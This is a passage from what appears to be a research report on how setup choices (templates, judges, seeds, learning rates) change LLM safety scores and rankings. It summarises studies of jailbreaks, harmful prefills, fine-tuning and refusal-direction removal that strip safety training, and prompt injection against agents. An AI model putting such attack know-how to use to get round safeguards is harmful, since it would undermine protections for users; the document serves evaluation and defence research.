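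The chat template causes a further problem, because a base model may never have seen its special tokens. Qwen trained these tokens in the 35B base model so that users could fine-tune it more efficiently with the official template. In a base model without this training, the unfamiliar tokens could distort the predictions. Removing them for the base model avoids this but gives the two models different inputs. Either way, some of the divergence between the models comes from format. Qi and colleagues don't state in their setup description how they formatted the requests for the base models.

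*ShallowDefend* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its models write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. The base model started answering immediately, so both the aligned model and an unaligned one diverged sharply from it at the first token and stayed apart from it throughout. The aligned and unaligned models diverged most from each other near the token that gave the decision. Someone who compared only the aligned model with its base could have mistaken the change of format for deep safety training.

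Averages per token aren't comparable between pairs of models with different tokenizers, so the tester should compare the total divergence over the same stretch of text. The totals still aren't perfectly comparable, because each position covers all the alternatives to the next token, and long and short tokens have different alternatives. A simpler quantity is the amount by which training lowered the log probability of the harmful text itself,

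ln Q(text) − ln P(text).

A measure that covers only the words in a given response depends much less on where the tokenizer cuts the text, but it leaves out what else the model might have written.

### Substitutes for a missing base

A tester could substitute a related model's base, for example by comparing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B-Base. The divergence between them would reflect differences in size and pretraining as well as the effect of safety training. If the larger model predicts ordinary words more confidently, the divergence could stay high throughout the response and make the safety training look deep. A tester could estimate this error by comparing Qwen3-8B with both its own base and Qwen3-14B-Base. If the two divergence curves have different shapes, the substitute is unsuitable. The problem is much smaller if the developer confirms that it trained the released model from the related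 base.

Comparing an aligned model with and without its template measures how much its behaviour depends on the template, since both runs use the same safety-trained weights. If the model refused just as firmly without the template, the divergence would be close to zero, and its safety training would seem to have had no effect. The models with the most robust safety training could therefore get the lowest scores.

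*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* used a related design, comparing the same model with and without added context before the request. The analysis covered the first 512 positions of 500 responses. It separated the effect of a token's position from the effect of the token itself by subtracting the average divergence at the positions where that token appeared. This check would also be useful in comparisons with a real base, because if words such as "sorry" diverge wherever they occur but usually occur at the start, a curve by position alone would exaggerate the importance of the start.

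A model released without a base checkpoint can instead be compared with a copy whose safety training has been removed. The copy has the same tokenizer and format as the original, which avoids most of the problems of comparing with a base checkpoint. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) compared Llama 2 7B Chat with a copy fine-tuned to comply and found, as Qi and colleagues did, that divergence was highest early in the response. This is not fully independent evidence for Qi's result. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the probabilities of the first few tokens most, so the early peak may partly reflect how the copy was made.

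In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used copies of models that others had modified without fine-tuning, by removing a single direction associated with refusal from the weights. They were studying how much safety training reduces usefulness in different languages, not how deep the training goes. Their models included Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, which are of particular interest here. They rejected ordinary base models as a reference because models without instruction training often can't hold a coherent conversation. A model trained to be helpful but not safe would be an ideal reference, but developers keep such models private.

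The team checked the method by training two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on 80,000 examples each. The versions shared 60,000 examples, and the remaining 20,000 covered safety for one version and other subjects for the second. A judge then compared the helpfulness of their responses to harmless requests, and the team used the win rate of the version without safety training to measure how much safety training reduced helpfulness.

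| Language | Two trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-32B and its altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |

Both methods gave the highest cost for English, but they disagreed by 14 points for Chinese. Yoon and colleagues think the released Qwen3-32B received more intensive safety training in Chinese. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out an error in the altered copy, and the two pairs also differ in size. Removing one direction may also leave some safety training in place, in which case divergence from the altered copy would understate the effect of that training. Yoon and colleagues cite a paper on this subject, *There is more to refusal in large language models than a single direction* (Joad and colleagues, 2026).

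Some researchers try to rebuild the base model instead. VentureBeat describes an attempt by a researcher named Morris to turn gpt-oss-20b back into something close to its original pretrained form. The result may be useful for studying less restricted text, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how closely it matches the original.

### Tests that need no base

A prefill test doesn't show how much safety training contributed to a model's ability to recover from harmful text. A high refusal rate at every prefill length can also mean that the model refuses too readily. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated their test on harmless mathematics, coding and general-knowledge questions, with prefills of up to 600 tokens. With several defences, the model refused more of these questions as the prefill grew longer, which would have looked like deeper safety in a test that used only harmful text.

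Qi's team showed that robustness measured by fine-tuning effort can differ from robustness measured by a prefill test. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which raised its divergence from the base model at later tokens. The table compares the attack success rates of the original and retrained models.

| Test | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
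| Harmful prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning to adopt an obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% |

The retrained model almost always recovered from a prefill, but fine-tuning still undid much of its safety training. Prefill results are therefore a poor substitute for fine-tuning results, and using only one kind of test would give an incomplete picture of the improvement.

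The measured effort also depends on the training settings. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on harmless dialogue summaries, its ASR rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they increased the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps instead of starting at its full value, the ASR reached only 3.8%. With the 100 harmful examples, the ASR was about 89% either way. Two laboratories could therefore report very different fine-tuning robustness for the same weights and data, even though neither needed a base checkpoint.

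## How model rankings change with the setup

A different template, prompt set or judge can change models' scores, the gaps between them, or their ranking. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. For example, a stricter judge might raise every ASR by ten points without changing the ranking. Someone choosing the safest model needs only the ranking. Someone deciding whether a safer model is worth a higher price also needs the gap, and a company that rejects any model with an ASR above 5% needs the score itself.

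### Kendall's tau and pairwise reversal

Suppose that four judges assess the same responses from four models and produce these invented ASRs.

| Model | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 12% | 26% |
| C | 24% | 34% | 22% | 21% |
| D | 40% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Compared with judge 1, judge 2 raises every score by ten points, so the gaps between models stay the same. Judge 3 changes the gaps but not the ranking, and judge 4 swaps the ranks of models B and C.

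Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings agree by looking at every pair of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead and reversed if they don't. With C concordant pairs, D reversed pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

τ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Four models form six pairs, and judges 1 and 4 rank the two models in one pair differently, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, which here is one in six.

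The same single swap among ten models, which form 45 pairs, would give a τ of 0.96. Tau also doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between models, so a swap between two nearly equal models counts as much as one between a very safe model and a very unsafe one.

### Twelve wordings of a judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang tested how a judge's instructions affect models' scores and rankings. Six models each answered the 400 HarmBench prompts once, at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 sets of instructions. These varied in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim check or one overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings with the same definition of harm.

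The table shows each model's lowest and highest one-shot ASR and the places it held, where 1 is the safest.

| Model | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR | Places, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 3 or 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3, 4 or 5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 4 or 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 6 |

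The models' order hardly changed across the 12 wordings, although their scores changed a great deal. Six wordings gave the same order as the table, and three more gave it with one tie. The other three each reversed one pair of adjacent models, either Kimi and Claude or Claude and GLM. In each reversal, the two models were at most 1.8 points apart, or about seven prompts out of 400.

The mean τ across all pairs of wordings was 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.96. On average, two wordings disagreed about the order of slightly less than one of the 15 pairs of models.

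The paper also reports much higher reversal rates. Xinran Zhang redrew the 400 prompts at random 1,000 times and checked whether any two of the 12 wordings disagreed about the order of two models. They did in 84% of the redraws for GLM and Claude, 68% for Kimi and Claude, 56% for GPT-4.1 and Kimi, and 52% for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax. One dissenting wording out of 12 is enough to count, so these figures are not the chance that two given wordings disagree. Still, the 52% figure conflicts with the paper's claim that MiniMax's first place is stable. In the actual results, MiniMax tied with GPT-4.1 once but never fell behind it. DeepSeek's last place was secure.

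The order stayed the same because the wordings mostly made the judge stricter or more lenient towards all the models with a substantial ASR. One of the strictest wordings called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator". The order can change if the models are judged with different wordings. DeepSeek had a higher ASR than Claude under all 12 wordings, but a reader who compared DeepSeek's 13.3% under one wording with Claude's 21.9% under another would conclude the opposite. The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 also varied with the wording, from 10 to 32 points.

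Scores on copyright prompts varied most, by 39.6 points between wordings, compared with 5.4 or less in every other category. These prompts make up a quarter of the set, so they alone could move an overall score by about ten points. HarmBench's original software check for copied text avoids this problem. Leaving out the copyright prompts would probably make the scores more stable, but the paper doesn't report a ranking without them.

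In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax M2 and GLM-5 each applied four of the 12 wordings. The average swing in a model's score fell slightly, from 13.4 to 11.4 points, but the ranking changed more, with the mean τ falling to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs in 15. One likely reason is that different judges make different mistakes on different models, which can reverse a ranking. The design can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording, and all three judges were also among the models tested.

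Both experiments used one fixed response per prompt. With new responses, the closely matched models might swap places even under the same instructions. Neither experiment had human labels, so nobody can tell which wording ranked the models most accurately.

### Evaluators in red-teaming tools

Companies often test models with automated scanners, which send many known attacks and report an ASR for each attack category. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman et al., 2026) examines Garak, a popular open-source scanner. About 82% of its built-in judges are rules, such as searches for particular strings. The team ran 25 attack categories against a Mistral model, a Cohere model and GPT-5-mini, then judged the same responses again with Grok 4.1.

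Grok and Garak's own judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. To see which was more accurate, the team used GPT-5.2 as a referee. In those 22 categories, Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72%. A person who labelled 200 of the responses agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. Garak's judges did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing all of them with Grok gave slightly lower accuracy than replacing 17.

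Erez and colleagues do not rank the three models, so their study gives direct evidence only about scores. However, in a category called Misleading, Garak's rule matched the referee on just 2% of responses. A judge that is wrong this often gives an ASR of roughly 100% minus the true value, so it would reverse the ranking of models that differ clearly in this category.

The team also gives each ASR an uncertainty range of up to 33 points either way, and observes that its width depends much more on the type of attack than on the model. The model ranking could still be wrong, because the ranges reflect only how often two judges disagree, not whether the errors raise or lower a particular model's ASR.

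### Running one judge again

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, even with the same instructions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured this for general leaderboards, which rank models by answer quality, not safety. Four judges each assessed stored answers from ten models ten times at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, the judge decides whether a model's answer beats one from a fixed reference model.

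With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of these comparisons. The result changed between runs for only 12.5% of the comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, two runs disagreed on only 0.13% of comparisons.

This had little effect on the rankings, because random changes in verdicts in one direction mostly cancelled out those in the other. The average τ between the rankings from two runs was 0.90 for the least consistent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.98 for Haiku. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five contained the same models in every run, but with Sonnet 4.5 the top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs because some models were almost tied.

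Replacing the judge changed the rankings more. Between different judges, τ on Arena-Hard ranged from 0.42 (13 of 45 pairs reversed) to 0.87 (three reversed). Only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which suggests that it may favour its own writing. However, a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off some of the longer answers, and the judges may have treated incomplete answers differently.

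Ayyagari also tested whether 500 prompts and one run of the judge were enough to distinguish models with neighbouring ranks. On Arena-Hard, they were not enough for six or seven of the nine neighbouring pairs. Even a perfectly consistent judge would have left five to seven pairs unresolved, because the choice of prompts was the main source of uncertainty. Running the judge again therefore does little to settle a close ranking, and adding prompts would help more. Safety judges usually label one response at a time instead of choosing between two, so their rates of disagreement may differ, but random changes in their verdicts should cancel out in the same way.

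### Short leaderboards and wide gaps

Most tests of whether a safety ranking is stable use only a few models, which can make the ranking look more stable than it is. The best evidence for this comes from outside safety. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared a ranking of six models based on crowdworkers' preferences with one based on experts' preferences. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the comparisons where each group was unanimous, yet the two rankings were identical (τ = 1.00).

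Switching from one group to the other moved each model's win rate by an amount with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. For the difference between two models, the standard deviation was s = 2.6. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, two models separated by a gap g swap places with probability

Φ(−g / s),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The closest two models in the ranking were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping and happened not to. With a gap of 4.3 points, the chance would have been 5%. Jha then spread different numbers of models evenly over the same range of scores.

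| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

Jha supports the calculation by resampling the real data, which also gave 28% for six models. This match is weaker support than it looks, because the gaps in the real data were uneven, and applying the formula to those gaps, with the pairs treated as independent, gives about 60%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the conclusion that rankings change more easily on crowded leaderboards doesn't depend on them.

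The ASRs of the six models in the judge-wording study spanned up to 37 points, and only models with similar ASRs switched places in the ranking. If 20 models had covered the same range, the same 12 wordings would probably have reversed many more pairs.

### Rankings of defences

Researchers also rank defences, usually by comparing a defended model with the original. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested two defences designed to survive fine-tuning. RepNoise, applied to Llama 2 7B Chat, is meant to turn the model's internal representations of harmful material into noise. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), is meant to remove knowledge about weapons from Llama 3 8B and keep it from coming back. A multiple-choice test measures that knowledge, and random guessing scores 25%.

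The original paper on TAR calls it the first method to prove robust in the demanding tests its team considered. Qi and colleagues kept to attacks by fine-tuning, as the original papers had, and changed details of the setup:

- **Random seed.** The original RepNoise code never shuffled the training data, so each attack had only one possible outcome. With shuffling and five runs, the worst run at two of the three learning rates left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Three attacks on TAR had originally brought its test score to between roughly 25% and 45%. Over five runs, the best result for each was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.
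- **Training code.** With a widely used Hugging Face program in place of the developers' own, the same attacks succeeded more consistently against both defences.
- **Learning rate.** One attack on TAR gave very uneven results, and occasionally failed, when the learning rate rose to its full value over 30 steps and then stayed there. It succeeded reliably when the rate rose over 100 steps and then declined.
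- **Template and reading of answers.** The first version of TAR scored about 25% without a chat template, when the tester looked only at the probabilities of the four answer letters. With Llama 3's template, and with people or GPT-4o reading the full answers, it scored above 45% before any fine-tuning. A second version didn't have this weakness but was too cautious about harmless biology questions.

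The defended models looked much more robust than the undefended ones with the original setups, but often looked about the same with the new setups. The change in setup removed the gap without making the defended models worse, but it would still change the decision of someone choosing a defence.

The learning-rate schedule can change how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning, so a single test may be misleading. Raising the rate gradually helped the attack on TAR, whose defence seems to rely on training becoming unstable in its first steps. But in the earlier experiment with harmless dialogue summaries, the same approach preserved most of Llama 2-Chat's safety. Using one schedule for every model could therefore favour some models for reasons that have little to do with how much effort an attacker needs.

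Rankings can also depend on how researchers combine results. The TAR paper's main table averages results over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Such an average depends on which variants the testers included. It also hides the few attacks that worked, even though an attacker needs only one. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even a thorough set of fine-tuning attacks is incomplete, because people who run open models themselves can change prompts or internal representations with fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

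### Fine-tuned models and random seeds

Fine-tuning also gives variable results when no attacker is involved. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 examples each and all safety-related questions removed. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data) and repeated every run with five random seeds. A trained classifier judged the checkpoints' responses to 440 unsafe requests.

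After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model, sampled at temperature 0.7, complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, the largest difference in the study. A range of nine points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. If two training methods with this much variation truly differed by five points, comparing one run of each would rank them in the wrong order about one time in five.

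The choice of seed could also have changed the conclusion about temperature. Averaged over five seeds, the Llama models complied more often at temperature 0.7 than at 0. But the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that someone who trained with only one seed might have found the reverse. For Mistral, temperature made no visible difference.

Other effects were large enough to be clear despite the variation. Training on either dataset raised compliance substantially under every seed, and more epochs raised it further or left it unchanged. Compliance rose far less when the team trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Fraser and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar training content does more damage than fine-tuning itself. They advise reviewers to weigh single runs of five models against five runs of one model. A ranking requires several runs of every model, so five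 runs of one model are useless on their own for that purpose.

### Choices tested for order and choices tested only for scores

Some of the setup choices covered so far have changed model rankings in experiments. Others have only been shown to change scores, so their effect on rankings is unknown.

| Choice | Effect on order |
|---|---|
| Judge's instructions | Three of 12 wordings reversed a pair among six models |
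| Judge model | About two of 15 pairs reversed, with the wording also changing |
| Chat template | Llama and Qwen swapped places when testers removed it; two fine-tuned copies of Llama 2-Chat swapped between templates |
| System prompt | Vicuna and Orca-2 swapped places; the order of providers in *RefusalBench* held |
| Responses per prompt | Two attacks swapped places |
| Fine-tuning setup | The advantage of two defences largely disappeared |

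The evidence on templates comes from pairs of models. Comparing two models can show that changing the template can reverse their ranking, but not how often this happens, and researchers are more likely to report a reversal than a ranking that held. Estimating the frequency would take a study like the one on judge wording, with several models and many templates.

The experiments described earlier on weight precision, the filter on added text and the missing white-space token measured changes in one model's score, so they don't show whether rankings change. HarmBench reported the effect of the length limit on ASRs, but not on rankings. Llama 2's 7B and 13B versions reacted differently to temperature, which suggests that temperature could change rankings, but those results don't include a ranking of several models at several temperatures. Even the effect of hosting services on scores is largely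 unmeasured.

### A public leaderboard that outsiders can check

*HELM Safety* (2024), which announced a public safety leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, complained that outsiders often couldn't verify safety evaluations. Its example was a British government report that didn't name the five language models it covered. The leaderboard runs the same five tests on every model and publishes the individual responses. The table shows October 2025 results for six models, all now superseded, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). Higher scores are better, and the last column is calculated from the others.

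| Model | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Average | Average without HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
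| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Without HarmBench, the gap between the best and worst average scores shrinks from 14 points to about 3.5, and the top three models are practically tied, but no two models swap places.

Individual tests rank the models differently. HarmBench and XSTest put six pairs of models in the same order and six in the opposite order, and the other three pairs are tied, so their τ is zero. Grok-4 is last on HarmBench but tied for second on XSTest. This is partly because XSTest also lowers a model's score for refusing harmless requests. BBQ counts for a fifth of the average, although it measures social bias rather than safety robustness.

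HarmBench's 400 prompts are enough to separate some of these models but not others. Even without pairing the prompts, GPT-5 leads Claude by about four standard errors, and Llama leads DeepSeek R1 by more than five. DeepSeek leads Grok by about two. Llama's one-point lead over Gemini is too small to rank them. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports scores for the same six models on a second Stanford test, where Gemini leads Llama by 0.74 to 0.71. This is the only one of the 15 pairs whose order differs from HarmBench, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.87.

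This agreement supports the broad order, from GPT-5 and Claude at the top to DeepSeek and Grok at the bottom, for requests sent without an attack. HELM sends the HarmBench prompts directly and uses its own safety classifier, whereas Mazeika and colleagues originally combined them with 16 attack methods and used a different judge. HELM also reuses old transcripts of attacks on earlier models as fixed prompts, according to Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*. The order therefore doesn't show which model best withstands an attacker who adapts to its refusals.

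HELM's setup also fixes some of the choices that can change a ranking. According to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* and *XSTest*, HELM runs both tests without a system prompt, so a company that adds its own could see a different ranking. The leaderboard has since grown to 81 models, so many models ranked next to each other are probably less than a point apart on HarmBench. The responses are public, so anyone can score them with a second judge and count how many pairs of models switch order, or run a paired test on any two models.

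### A government comparison with a very wide gap

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Under jailbreak attacks, DeepSeek's models answered 94% of malicious requests and the American models 8%, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

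For a judge to create this gap between two equally safe groups, its true positive rate or false positive rate would have to differ between them by at least 86 points. In the study of 25 models described earlier, switching judges changed a model's ASR by at most 24 points. Changing the template can have a larger effect, but even the 53-point change seen in a fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat would not close the gap.

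The order of the two groups under these attacks is therefore fairly reliable, but the order within the American group is not. TechRepublic puts those models between 5% and 12%, close enough that a modest difference in judge errors could reorder them. TechRepublic also reports that the attacks were public jailbreak prompts. Some developers may have trained their models to resist those prompts, so the gap between the groups could be narrower for new ones.

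According to the article, CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of through the companies' services. This can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. If only DeepSeek's models were run locally, the evaluation compared models without a service's filters to services that may filter requests and responses. That would fairly test what users encounter in each case, but it wouldn't test the models' safety training alone. The US Commerce Secretary, quoted by NIST, presented the evaluation as evidence that "American AI dominates", which makes it more important that outsiders can check such details.

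CAISI described its choice of attacks more fully in a later assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which measured how often hidden instructions in emails, calendar events and documents could take over an AI agent. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model, used one set of scenarios to pick the most effective attack for each task and type of document, and then measured that attack's ASR on new scenarios. Each model therefore faced the attacks that had worked best against it, and the new scenarios kept lucky results during selection from inflating the score.

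## Proposed standard protocols

Many of the differences described so far would disappear if every tester followed the same procedure. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both published in 2024, were early attempts at a shared procedure. Each combined a prompt set with a judge so that researchers could test new attacks and defences under the same conditions as older ones. Researchers still use both, but often with their own prompts, templates or judges, so two HarmBench scores may come from quite different tests.

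Four newer proposals standardize other parts of the test. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) provides a toolbox for attacking open-weight models with correctly formatted inputs. *PandaGuard* includes a benchmark of 49 models and 19 attacks. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures how well safety training survives changes to a model's weights or internal representations. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the first complete results from an industry benchmark of chat attacks.

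| Protocol | What it fixes | What it leaves open or outside the test | Judge and human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 prompts; responses of up to 512 tokens | Attack effort; over-refusal; training on the public prompts | Its own classifier, developed with 600 human-labelled responses |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts; what the attacker may access | Training on the public prompts | Llama 3 70B, checked against three experts on 300 responses |
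| *AdversariaLLM* | Templates, special tokens and tokenization; records of attack effort | Prompt set, system prompt, decoding, weight precision and size of the attack budget | Tester picks from 13 judges and arranges any human check |
| *PandaGuard* | The helper model that attacks and defences use; the score that counts as success | Attack effort; over-refusal | Compares string matching with three language models |
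| TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues | Training data, number of tuning trials and permitted loss of ability | Template and training settings, which it tunes for each model and attack | Two versions of the StrongREJECT judge; the team read small samples |
| MLCommons v1.0, by Maple and colleagues | 264 prompts, the attacks and the safety standard | Longer conversations, images and AI agents | Several language models, calibrated against human labels |

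The proposals also differ in how they handle the template. *AdversariaLLM* uses each developer's intended template, with corrections. TamperBench tries three general formats and keeps the most damaging one. MLCommons sends requests through a system's ordinary interface and treats any template or system prompt behind it as part of the system.

Public bodies and standards organizations also work on testing practice. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a general framework for evaluating language models. MLCommons contributed to international standards work on how to disclose benchmark results responsibly (ISO/IEC 42119-8).

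### Correct inputs and matched effort

Tim Beyer led the critique of safety evaluations cited throughout this report and is the contact author for *AdversariaLLM*, a toolbox that implements many of his team's recommendations. It tokenizes the whole conversation at once to check that a user could have typed an attack. In 3,000 runs of one search attack, this check caught 2% more impossible inputs than earlier programs, and 94% of the runs contained some. Together with other tokenization fixes, including the white-space correction described earlier, the check raised ASRs by up to 28% on some models.

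The toolbox also addresses variation caused by dates and batching. Some chat templates insert the current date, so the input changes if someone repeats the test on another day. *AdversariaLLM* therefore saves every token the model received. Batching means processing several prompts at once to save time. When the prompts differ in length, a model may write different text than it would for each prompt alone, even with greedy decoding. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard code reproduced the one-at-a-time response, up to 256 tokens, 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the toolbox's own code.

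Even with correct inputs, a comparison is unfair if one attack gets more effort than another. Beyer and colleagues recommend either fixing the effort and comparing success rates, or fixing the success rate and comparing effort. If the attacks differ in both, the comparison usually means little unless one attack is better on every measure. Their example is a search attack that other papers often call inefficient. Those papers run it with its default settings, which use many steps, although it reaches a high success rate with far fewer.

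Effort can mean the number of times the attacker runs the model, the time taken, the computation or the money spent. *AdversariaLLM* records the first three, and separates the effort of finding an attack prompt from the effort of sampling responses to it. A single total would hide how the effort depends on the number of times the prompt is used. Suppose one attack needs 10,000 runs to find a prompt that then works every time, while another needs no search but takes 500 responses for each success. The second takes far fewer runs to get one harmful answer, but if many people reuse the first attack's prompt, the first takes fewer runs in total after about 20 uses.

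*PandaGuard* equalizes a different part of the effort, the second language model that some attacks use to write their prompts. It gives every such attack the same one, Llama-3.1-8B, because a stronger model may make an attack's method look better than it is. *PandaGuard* concludes that the remaining differences come only from the design of the attacks. This goes too far, because a method that depends on skilled writing may suffer more from a small model than one that fills in a fixed text. According to the comparison in *AdversariaLLM*, *PandaGuard* also doesn't track attack budgets.

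The benchmark counts an attack as successful only when the judge gives the response the top score of 10, which keeps attack success rates (ASRs) low. Without added defences, the ASR was below 3% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 and above 20% for DeepSeek-R1, all now old models. String matching on the same responses agreed with the language-model judges at barely above chance level, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07 to 0.13.

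### Why TamperBench tunes every attack

Fine-tuning attacks have many settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training steps. A setting that is too weak leaves a model's safety training intact, while one that is too strong can ruin the model's general ability. Suppose a low learning rate breaks model A but not model B, and a high one breaks B but makes A incoherent. Testing only at the low rate would rank B as more robust, and testing only at the high rate would rank A as more robust, even though an attacker who could try both rates would break either model.

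Published claims about defences show the same problem. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but outside testers found that the best ones withstood only several hundred.

TamperBench runs an automated search of 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. After each trial, it measures how harmful the model's answers are, using the StrongREJECT score from 0 to 1, and how many of 560 general-knowledge and reasoning questions the model answers correctly. It discards trials in which accuracy fell by more than 10% of its original value, then reports the most harmful of the rest. Without this limit, the most harmful trial for Qwen3-8B under one attack cut its accuracy from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged would probably be of little use to an attacker.

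The goal is thus to estimate the worst result an attacker can get from 40 tuning attempts while keeping the model useful. The highest of 40 measured scores will be slightly too high, because chance partly determines which trial scores highest. The accuracy limit is also imprecise. It allows a model that starts at 45% to fall by 4.5 points, and the standard error of one score on 560 questions is about 2 points.

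All 21 models in the main test had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90, so the benchmark provides little basis for ranking them. Smaller models sometimes scored lower, but mostly because they wrote poorer harmful answers, not because they refused more. Under one attack in a smaller experiment, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

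Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. The released version of TAR, discussed in the previous section, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but answered only 18% of the ability questions correctly, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. When a language model marked the answers instead, TAR's accuracy rose to 24%.

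The strength of the attack determines whether a defence looks useful. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defence they tuned still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

The choice of judge changes some comparisons too. The table shows average scores after malicious tampering under two versions of the StrongREJECT judge.

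| Model | GPT-4o-mini with written instructions | Fine-tuned small model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, after instruction training | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with the CRL defence | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Both judges rate the trained Qwen model as less harmful after tampering than its base. The CRL defence, which changes how a model represents harmful requests internally, has no effect according to one judge and a modest effect according to the other.

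The team tuned every attack except the one on internal representations. That attack takes seven to eight times as much computation as fine-tuning, so they ran it with fixed settings. It did comparatively little damage to the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but this may be partly because it wasn't tuned for them.

### How the MLCommons benchmark holds things constant

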